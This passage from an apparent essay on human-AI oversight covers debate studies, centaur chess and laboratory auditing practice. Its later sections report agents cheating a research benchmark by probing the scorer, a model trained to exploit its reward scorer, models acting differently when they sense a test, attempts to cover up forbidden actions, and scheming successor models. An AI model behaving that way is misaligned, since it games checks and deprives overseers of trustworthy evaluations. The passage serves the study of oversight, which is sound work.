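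The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it would in ordinary use. The adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge gains nothing by deferring to it, whereas a good model choosing its own answer may be right 75% or 95% of the time. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method beat consulting a leading modern model that could choose its own answer. Kenton and colleagues had made a similar comparison with AI judges and found that debate gave no consistent overall advantage, although judges did better with debate when the model was wrong. For an overseer, that improvement might justify some loss of accuracy when the model is right.

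### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges who already had views on the topic, unlike the judges of the hidden stories, who usually began with no idea which answer was right. Thirty-four accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 were sceptics. Both groups judged factual claims about the disease after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser. The AIs could cite reference sources, and the adviser again argued for a randomly chosen side.

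Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The benefit was clearest for people who accepted the consensus, who reached 71% with debate and 56% with an adviser. Sceptics reached 69% with debate and 64% with an adviser, a difference that could be due to chance. Sceptics therefore did not reject the debates outright.

When the single adviser correctly disagreed with a judge, the judge switched to the right answer in 62 of 83 sessions. When it wrongly disagreed, the judge abandoned the right answer in 71 of 140. People could therefore partly tell good arguments from bad ones, but they still lost more right answers than they gained. Among those who accepted the consensus, judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of sessions with an adviser and 8.6% with debate.

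Debate also gave judges a better sense of when they might be wrong. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with one adviser. Judges with one adviser would have scored better, at 0.25, by always saying 50%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* (2026) extended this work to 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about their topic. Each person judged only one case, so practice could not affect the results.

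| Experiment | Debaters and advisers | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 57.6% |

In the newest of these experiments, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, which is only modestly better than a coin toss. Their confidence helped to identify the better verdicts. In a larger pool that included people from the group experiments, judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident.

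Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A developer with several judges might therefore do better to collect their verdicts separately than to have them discuss the debate.

The same questions were much easier for AI models. Without debate, GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of them, Gemini 3 Flash on 93% and even the small Gemma-3-4B on 72%. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90%, but lowered Gemma's to 48% and may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's. Recruiting people with false beliefs made the human scores look worse. Still, a hybrid that relied on these people's verdicts after a debate would have been less accurate than one that accepted Gemma's answers from before debate. The experiment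 shows that debate can help people, but not that it produces a hybrid more capable than its components.

Rahman and colleagues found a smaller gap on the COVID-19 claims. AI judges that read debates were 69.8% accurate, almost the same as people. When the researchers gave the AI judges human-like profiles, including beliefs about COVID-19, their accuracy rose to 78.5%.

### Winning debates through style

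Debate trains an AI to tell the truth only if the truth tends to win. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style could decide the winner instead. The researchers generated debates about who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They placed helpful information early, made the speeches longer, added professional-sounding jargon or used logical fallacies. Sometimes they gave this advantage to the side accusing the true culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect.

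Across 369 judges, the rewriting shifted verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish the effect of any one technique. It also used only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so techniques without this screening might have less effect. Training, however, effectively does similar screening, because it reinforces whatever wins. Wells and colleagues (2026) saw debaters learn to exploit a weaker AI judge, although the training also made answers to mathematical problems more accurate.

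Noticing the manipulation seemed to help. The 30% of judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. These judges may have been more careful readers, so telling everyone to look at the physical evidence might not work as well.

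Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63% versus 41%). Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the truthful side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap could instead be due to two of the mysteries being easier. Going by these figures, judges were right only about half the time overall, even though both debaters knew all the facts and were told not to invent any.

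### Which partner is stronger

Human-AI combinations have also had disappointing results outside AI oversight. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experimental studies of such combinations from 2020 to 2023. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear difference.

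Combinations of people and AI usually beat both partners when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also lost accuracy when making decisions and gained when creating content. Someone judging a strong model's work with an AI partner may well face both unfavourable conditions, because judging is a decision and the AI may be better at it.

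Jain and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking people only about sentences where their AI's confidence was low and people were still more accurate than it was. Writing a critique with CriticGPT is also closer to creating content than choosing an answer is, which may be one reason the human-CriticGPT pairs did comparatively well. But an overseer eventually has to turn the critique into a verdict.

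### Help that people can check

Assistance seems to work best when people can check it faster than they could do the work themselves. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this kind of help on lawsuits to which the defendant had not responded. Reviewers decided whether each case met a list of legal requirements. Those with the AI assistant outperformed unassisted reviewers by a wider margin than the assistant alone did. A reviewer can look up the relevant document for each requirement, much as the toxicologist can open a cited paper.

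An AI's conclusion is harder to use well, even with an explanation. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Bansal and colleagues found that simple explanations generally made people trust an AI too much and reduced the team's accuracy. Teams also did worse when people saw the AI's answer before attempting the problem themselves. Results since then have mostly been similar. People given a single adviser's argument or a finished answer tended to move towards it whether or not it was right, and in Shi and colleagues' experiment, assisted raters corrected fewer of the model's errors than unassisted raters did.

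Arguments for both sides gave people more protection, helping them when GPT-3.5 answered wrongly and keeping more of the COVID-19 judges from abandoning correct beliefs. But two opposing outputs made no clear difference in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Critics also help people catch more problems, as long as the critic raises them.

Some of the difference comes from the judges. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI had suggested, and those with a more favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected. Participants also showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors when reporting meant extra work. A developer could therefore improve oversight somewhat by choosing sceptical judges and making it as easy to disagree with the AI as to agree.

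The toxicologist could write down a verdict before seeing the model's, then read the quotations and the best case against their own verdict. The developer could also plant errors in some reports to see how many the toxicologist catches, but the planted errors would have to resemble the model's own. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs people inserted were more severe on average, and harder for reviewers to spot, than the ones ChatGPT had produced.

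## Human-machine teams in chess and other fields

The experiments with human judges each tested people alongside one generation of AI. To find out whether a hybrid keeps its lead as its components improve, we need a record that covers many generations, such as the one from chess. People have played competitive games in partnership with chess engines (programs that choose moves) since 1998, the year after IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

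### Playing with a computer

In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov describes a match in León, Spain, in which he and Veselin Topalov each had a PC running a chess engine. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. With computers they drew 3–3, and Kasparov thought the engines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. The match suggests that engines can narrow the gap between two people. It doesn't show whether either team would have beaten an engine playing alone, because both sides were teams.

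A 2005 "freestyle" tournament allowed that comparison because entrants could use any mixture of people and computers. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, failed to reach the last eight. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary PCs. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000 points higher. A player with that deficit and no computer would expect to score about one point in 317 games.

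Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer, and could even beat strong players with a machine and a worse process. Cramton and Stephen explained their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on their experience or on agreement between engines. Each then explored different continuations, and they compared the promising ones across engines. They considered one of their main strengths to be knowing how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position. At one point in the decisive game of the final, almost every engine ranked the same pawn move first. They played a queen move instead, because it would force their opponent to misplace his queen before he could advance his central pawns.

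Calling these players "weak" is misleading, because their ratings measured how well they played without help, not how well they ran engines. Stephen had also tested the opening of that game in hundreds of earlier games on the tournament's website. The final consisted of one win and three draws. The result is good evidence that skill at using engines mattered, but little evidence that process matters more than playing strength in general.

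### How long the lead lasted

The tournament was the first of eight held between 2005 and 2008. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that human-machine teams, often called centaurs, consistently finished first. Their margin may have been shrinking by 2007. That year, a 32-processor computer playing alone came first in a qualifying stage with 112 entrants (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It then finished sixth of ten in the final, which a husband-and-wife team won (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

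In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, later compared the quality of moves by freestyle teams and by computers playing alone. He used a 2013 engine to check 850 freestyle performances and almost as many computer performances from the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, each should have supplied about half of the best performances. Freestyle teams supplied 85 of the top 100 when performances were ranked by how often the moves matched the 2013 engine's choice. They did slightly worse than the computers when performances were ranked by the average size of their errors, possibly because many of the best computer performances came from matches with more thinking time than the freestyle teams had.

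Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* says that in 2008 people contributed by stopping the computer from wasting time on unpromising moves, looking closely at positions where programs disagreed, and laying traps in the opening. It concludes that this advantage is about to end, if it has not ended already.

By 2017 it was hard to find any advantage for centaurs (human-engine teams) over engines playing alone. In a freestyle event with a $20,000 prize fund, about 89% of games were drawn. After 20 rounds, an entrant listed as an engine playing alone had 11.5 points, and several of the leading centaurs had 11, according to figures that a participant posted in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. Some entrants played part of the event as centaurs and part with only an engine. Two of them did better as centaurs and another did better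 with the engine alone. However, each played few games in either mode, and the participant found that the organisers had mislabelled some games.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days to think about a move, and the rules allow them to use engines. If people can still improve on an engine's play, they have the best chance of doing so in this form of chess.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes his contribution in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one older game, the engines of the day favoured a line that left him a pawn ahead in an ending his opponent could easily draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to an ending he could win, which the engines had missed because they could not search far enough ahead. He says such opportunities became much rarer once neural networks improved the engines. When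 he checked his old games with the new engines, he found serious errors in almost every game.

The results of major events changed too. The figures for the two latest finals come from the International Correspondence Chess Federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) and the next year's report (Tani, 2026).

| Event | Winner's wins minus losses |
|---|---|
| 5th world championship, before useful engines | 12 |
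| North American Invitational, 1996 | 9 |
| 32nd world championship final | 2, including a win from a clerical error |
| 33rd final, finished in August 2025 | 1, because an opponent died |
| 34th final, 54% complete in August 2026 | 0 so far |

In the 33rd final, 126 of 136 games were draws. The other ten were wins against a player who had died, so ten people shared the title. Every completed game in the 34th final has been a draw.

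Edwards denies that he won simply by having the best computers. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he writes that he thought of the new opening moves and long-term plans himself and used computers to check them. In one game of the final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring his pieces until his opponent had to advance a pawn. He believed he could force a further advance, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. He tried another plan and the game still ended in a draw, though he may well have seen something the engines missed.

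### More people or more computing time

A reader of *Cyborg Periods* asked for clear evidence that people's contribution to chess had become negligible, given that a player can always copy the engine's moves. Kulveit replied that a team might not be worse than its engine, but that money spent on more hardware would probably replace anything the person added. He therefore put chess in the AI period, the last of the three periods into which he and Hadshar divide a field's history. He also warned against comparing engines' ratings with those of correspondence players, because engine tournaments usually give every program the same hardware.

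The correspondence results cannot settle this dispute, because every entrant is a person with access to engines, so the games don't show how such a team would do against an engine playing alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, mapped 84 recent lines of chess research and found that human-AI collaboration had received comparatively little attention.

According to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025), about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are drawn. These draws hide any remaining differences between players. An event that began in November 2025 is testing a finer scoring system, in which a player who finishes a drawn game with more material can get three points while the opponent gets one. This might reveal small human contributions that ordinary scoring misses, but it also changes what the players are trying to achieve.

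Under the spending test from the discussion of *Cyborg Periods*, a field is in the cyborg period if the best way to spend a budget includes both people and AI, and would still include both if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, moving another dollar to human labour makes the result worse, because either the system loses computing power or the person adds mistakes.

Chess in 2005 fits the cyborg period. Two people with household computers won a tournament in which special-purpose supercomputers did badly, so more processors were probably not the best way to spend another thousand dollars. In correspondence chess today, spending another thousand dollars on anything may make almost no difference. A good desktop computer is probably enough to draw nearly every game, and nothing in the finals suggests that a faster one would win. If a draw is the best available result and an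 engine can get it alone, the cheapest successful team doesn't include a person. This supports Kulveit's classification, but not his assumption that more hardware would produce better results.

As another test, the reader suggested waiting until correspondence chess became so dull that people stopped playing. People still play, and entries for the first stage of the world championship rose by 23% in 2026. However, the federation could not find 17 qualified players willing to start the 34th final, so it began with 15. People also play because they enjoy it, so the number of entrants is a poor measure of what they add.

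### Advantages that are hard to use

People may stop helping before they run out of useful things to contribute. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested this with a simulated team of two neural networks, Maia and Leela. Maia had learned to imitate strong human amateurs, while Leela had learned only by playing against itself. When the two recommended different moves, a "manager" chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against another engine, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

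| Player or team, with partners of similar strength | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a strong chess engine, best version | 0.50 |
| Team managed by a network trained on the partners' results | 0.54 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The best engine manager would have scored about 0.94 if it had chosen its own moves, yet it was a worse manager than a network that was given only the position and not the two recommendations. One explanation is that the engine evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. The trained network had learned which partner tended to do better in which positions. Cramton and Stephen's knowledge of their engines' habits may have helped them in a similar way.

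Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions and kept Maia the same, much as engines improve while people do not. Both realistic managers still improved on Leela alone when the gap was moderate, but neither did when it was larger. The oracle still made large gains while choosing Maia only occasionally. Some of Maia's moves were therefore still valuable, but they were concentrated in a few decisions that the other managers could not identify.

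The oracle's score overstates what a real team could achieve, because the oracle knew how the opponent would reply. Maia also cannot plan with its partner or investigate a position for several days, as Edwards can. Even so, the simulation suggests that a hybrid can lose its advantage long before the person loses the opportunity to correct the AI. The safety experiments by Shi and colleagues had a similar result, in that a large gain was possible but no selection rule achieved it.

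### Where people still add something

The spending test has a different result in fact-checking. The AI that Jain and colleagues used had already checked each sentence many times, so more runs would probably have changed few verdicts, whereas people did improve on them. Another dollar was therefore probably better spent on human labour than on more runs of the same model. Putting it towards a better model might have been at least as useful, but the experiment did not test this. On the wider range of tasks that Xu and colleagues tried, people added almost nothing, so much of the money spent on them would have been wasted.

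In medicine, whether adding a doctor improves on the AI alone seems to depend on how the team uses the doctor. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians working with an AI did no better than the AI alone, so paying them to review its answers might have achieved nothing. But combining physicians' diagnoses with those of models did help in the study by Zöller and colleagues, so a doctor who is a poor judge of an AI's answer may still be worth paying for an independent diagnosis.

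*Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) describes work with the Mayo Clinic on reducing hospital readmissions after transplants, in which researchers fed medical experts' intuitive judgements into a machine-learning model. The combined model did best, followed by the algorithm alone. Even the best expert did significantly worse than the algorithm. Saghafian's own laboratory did this research, and the article argues for wider use of such combinations, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

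The transplant team used experts' judgements as an input and limited how much they could influence the model. Unlike chess teams, it did not have to decide case by case whether an expert should overrule the algorithm. A team using this method can benefit from people who are usually wrong when they disagree with the AI, provided that their mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn.

To learn that pattern, however, the researchers needed to know what happened to the patients. Saghafian and Idan also cite psychological research suggesting that people should trust intuition only when it comes from long experience in a stable environment with reliable feedback. Doctors can eventually find out whether a patient returned to hospital, but a toxicologist who approves a report with a well-hidden omission may never learn about the omission.

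### From chess to supervision

Some of what made freestyle teams successful should help an overseer. The toxicologist could learn which kinds of study a model tends to misread, compare models that fail differently, and concentrate on where they disagree. It would make more sense to choose overseers by their record in this work than by their knowledge of toxicology alone, just as unaided chess ratings were a poor predictor of who would win in 2005.

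But chess players learned these skills from thousands of games with undisputed results, and Shoresh and Loewenstein's trained manager also depended on such results. No result settles whether a model is aligned the way checkmate settles a game, and a verdict that looks successful may only mean that nobody has found the problem yet. An overseer could practise on planted faults, but would then become skilled at finding the kinds of faults that people already know how to plant.

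Chess players could also assume that their engines were honest, because nothing in an engine's design rewards it for misleading the player. When Fritz and Shredder agreed on a move, Cramton and Stephen had to worry that both programs had overlooked something, but not that the programs were colluding against them. An overseer's AI components, however, may share a hidden aim, and they might agree because of it. The argument that a person can safely copy the AI's answer also fails, because that answer may be the misbehavior the person needs to detect.

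The rules of chess also stayed the same while engines improved, so engines made fewer and fewer mistakes that mattered. AI models, by contrast, keep taking on new kinds of work. New work may create new mistakes for people to correct, which would extend the cyborg period, but people may also understand that work less well, which would shorten it. How quickly people became unnecessary in chess is therefore a weak guide to how long they will remain useful as overseers.

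Finally, the rules of chess define winning, whereas part of an overseer's job is to decide what people want. Assuming a well-aligned AI, the commenter who proposed the spending test thought that human preferences and feedback would remain very valuable even in the AI period, and was unsure whether a field that still needed them belonged in that period. If the question in the pesticide report is how much risk to farm workers is acceptable in return for cheaper food, paying people to deliberate may remain worthwhile however good the models become at toxicology, but their deliberation would not reveal that the model had left out a study.

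## How laboratories use people and models to test and align models

AI companies already test new models with teams of people and models, and they publish some of the results in documents called system cards. People choose what to test for and decide whether to release the model. In between, models write many of the tests, play the roles in them and grade the results, so they determine much of what the people see.

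### Testing before a release

Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses models to run most of each test. A person writes a short instruction, such as to check whether the tested model will cover up a mistake. An auditor model then invents a situation, plays the user and fakes the output of any software the tested model tries to use. Another model scores the exchange.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an AI investigator also examined each transcript using tools that inspect the model's internal activity. A judge model gave scores from 1 to 10, with 6 or higher meaning that some internal state had affected what the model did. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of the audits, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice it made. The figure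 for Claude Opus 5 was 32%.

The system card, cheema complains, gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 audits, and awareness of the test affects its choices in 430 of those audits. If the awareness doesn't change how often it misbehaves, 2% is a fair estimate of the rate in real use. If all 20 cases come from the other 570 audits, the rate is 3.5% when the model isn't reacting to a test. If the model misbehaves only because it thinks nothing is at stake, the rate in real use could be close to zero.

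Models have also taken over some of the search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders who find them, and in February 2026 it set a goal of matching all of these hundreds of people with an internal method. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed in October, after a comparison of an automated system with several months of outside attempts on its biological-weapons safeguards. Jailbreaks suit automated search because staff can confirm that one works by running it themselves, without trusting the system that found it, although they still have to trust the system when it finds none.

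In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model to debug the software that was evaluating it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way.

Staff still make the decisions about risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

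In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who regularly reviews these cards, describes more bluntly how the company reaches such judgements: it gathers a lot of data, "and then we vibe". He thinks most of the decisions are good and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low. But he disputes the company's decision on one threshold for AI autonomy, citing an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. He also wants to know what result would have crossed the next threshold for biological risk.

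That last request seems right for oversight in general. The staff are the part of the hybrid that doesn't share the model's faults. But unless someone says in advance which results would stop a release, it is hard to tell whether the staff are judging each new result or getting used to a gradual rise.

### Searching for a planted fault

Developers can test an auditing method by deliberately giving a model a problem and checking whether auditors find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the automatic scorer used in its training, even by exploiting the scorer's known errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included searches of the training data, trick questions and tools that pick out patterns in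 the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but four teams are a small sample. The successful teams also had access that an outside overseer often lacks, and the fault was one that Marks and colleagues knew how to create.

Anthropic later used the same model to test AI auditors equipped with a new tool. When a language model processes text, it represents its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models to work as a pair. The first turns an activation $h$ into a written description $z$. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation as $\hat{h}(z)$. Training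 adjusts both to reduce the average error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2.$$

If the description omits something important, the second model can't reconstruct it and the error rises. The finished pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The description stays readable largely because the researchers first trained the pair on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then penalised drift from that starting point. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026), the data scientist Philipp Dubach cautions that the inner-monologue voice is partly inherited from those summaries, because Opus 4.5 wrote them by imagining what a model's thoughts would sound like.

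The descriptions do contain real information, however. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another case, the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the change back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

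When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the tool to AI agents auditing the model that had the hidden objective, the agents did better than agents with other tools. The technology site Noqta reports that agents succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and under 3% without it. Dubach adds that this advantage applies only when the auditors can't see the training data, because otherwise a keyword search finds the fault in seconds.

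Running many agents, each with a 13% success rate, is less useful than it may sound. Twenty independent attempts would find the fault at least once about 94% of the time, but copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently. Somebody would also have to recognise a correct report among mostly wrong ones, and in a real audit that person wouldn't know whether there was any fault to find.

### What an overseer learns from internal activity

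Tools like this are directly relevant to informed oversight. If the copy that wrote the pesticide report had cited a source without disclosing that it had been retracted, a description of the copy's activations at that citation might mention the retraction, and the toxicologist would then know what to check.

This matters more as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic had been trying to explain neural networks completely, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including investigating why models misbehaved. Some recent cases involved cyberattacks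 on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described it as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their descriptions can get details wrong, such as naming a king whom a passage about a historical dynasty never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. An investigator can use such a tool to form a suspicion and then confirm it another way, but a monitor that has to decide at once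 whether to stop an agent has less opportunity to check.

The researchers also had no direct way to verify what a model believes, so they could only check that the tool behaved sensibly. For example, its descriptions indicated more awareness of being tested during tests than in real conversations, and less when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Both models in the pair also start as copies of the model they describe, so the tool could share that model's blind spots. Dubach argues that the technique stays reliable only while the audited model stays fixed. Training a model until the tool's descriptions of it looked harmless would raise Karnofsky's worry that the model might only look safe.

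The UK's AI Security Institute takes a similar view of monitoring as a whole in its *Technical primer* (2026). It says that many techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

### Assessors from outside

A laboratory can also bring in evaluators who are independent of both the model and the staff who built it. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*,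 which covers METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. METR had already found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

These assessors can question the judgements that staff keep for themselves, which improving the models' testing would not do. If the assessors use the laboratory's models to read the same transcripts, they are less of a safeguard against faults that those models share.

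### When models do the research

Models also increasingly help find ways to fix the problems that testing identifies. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. This problem bears on every hybrid, because if it could be solved reliably, an overseer wouldn't have to be more capable than the component it oversees.

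The researchers used small models for both parts. One had about 0.5 billion weights and the other about 4 billion. The weak model labelled examples, for instance by choosing the better of two chat replies, and the strong model learned from those labels. Let $w$ be the weak model's score, $c$ the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and $s$ its score after training with only the weak model's help. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

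$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s-w}{c-w}.$$

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five further days, at a cost of about $18,000. If $w$ were 60% and $c$ were 80%, these PGRs would mean scores of 64.6% for the people and 79.4% for the agents.

The comparison favours the agents somewhat. They worked a combined 800 hours, which two people could not have done in a week. They could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, and the researchers acknowledge that this let the agents tune their methods to the test.

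It also let the agents cheat. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak supervisor. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries.

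People then checked whether the best methods worked elsewhere, and the results got steadily less impressive:

| Where the researchers tried the agents' methods | Result |
|---|---|
| Chat replies, where the agents developed them | PGR of 0.97 for the best method |
| Mathematics | 0.94 for the best method, 0.75 for the second |
| Coding | 0.47 for the best method; the second did harm |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system | A gain of 0.5 points, within the noise |

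Wen and colleagues suspect that the last result reflects how they applied the method, since they tried only one idea with one simple way of scoring. Even so, the first row alone would have badly misled a developer.

This project was a hybrid of sorts, in which people did little of the daily work. They chose the problem and the measure, noticed the cheating and picked the further tests. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the human baseline. The agents also did worse when people prescribed a detailed workflow.

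In August 2026, a follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Agents found training methods that reduced this misbehaviour without making the model less capable, and the best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also still reduced misbehaviour in a Petri audit and on a model 4.5 times as large. These checks are stronger evidence than the original score because the agents hadn't been improving their methods against them.

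### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

The agents in these studies worked on problems that people had set. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also used problems set by people to measure how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments and interpreted the results while a separate, fixed agent wrote the code. The study compared models with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. To reach the same score, the experts' best attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

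This efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, so the models now reach a given result much more quickly. Their final scores have not accelerated and have kept doubling about every 14.6 months.

Models do worse at deciding what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers in four areas later wrote. The proposals matched the human papers much less closely than those papers matched one another. The models were better at identifying a field's directions than at proposing the concrete approaches its researchers pursued.

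Judging other people's proposals is closer to oversight. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

Both of these tests treat human preferences as the standard, so a low score could mean that a model's judgement is either worse or better than the field's. For now, though, they suggest a reason to keep people in the team, one that *TasteVal* would not reveal. Anthropic counters that agents might make up for poor taste by trying a very large number of ideas. This works only if someone can tell which ideas succeeded, and the company accepts that evaluation would then become the bottleneck.

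### When one model vouches for the next

Bowkis and colleagues, whose warning about correlated evidence came up earlier, argue that this bottleneck could be fatal. Their target is a plan in which people and many copies of Agent $N$ research how to align Agent $N+1$. The team ends with an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of

$$P(\text{Agent } N+1 \text{ is not scheming} \mid \text{evidence}).$$

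An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate for Agent $N+1$ is good enough, the developer deploys it, and it then helps assess Agent $N+2$. As in Christiano's proposal, trust passes from each model to its successor.

The plan could fail because Agent $N$ sabotages the research, or because the team knows it has found no solution. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside. They argue that even if the agents are not scheming, the team could become confident in a badly misaligned successor.

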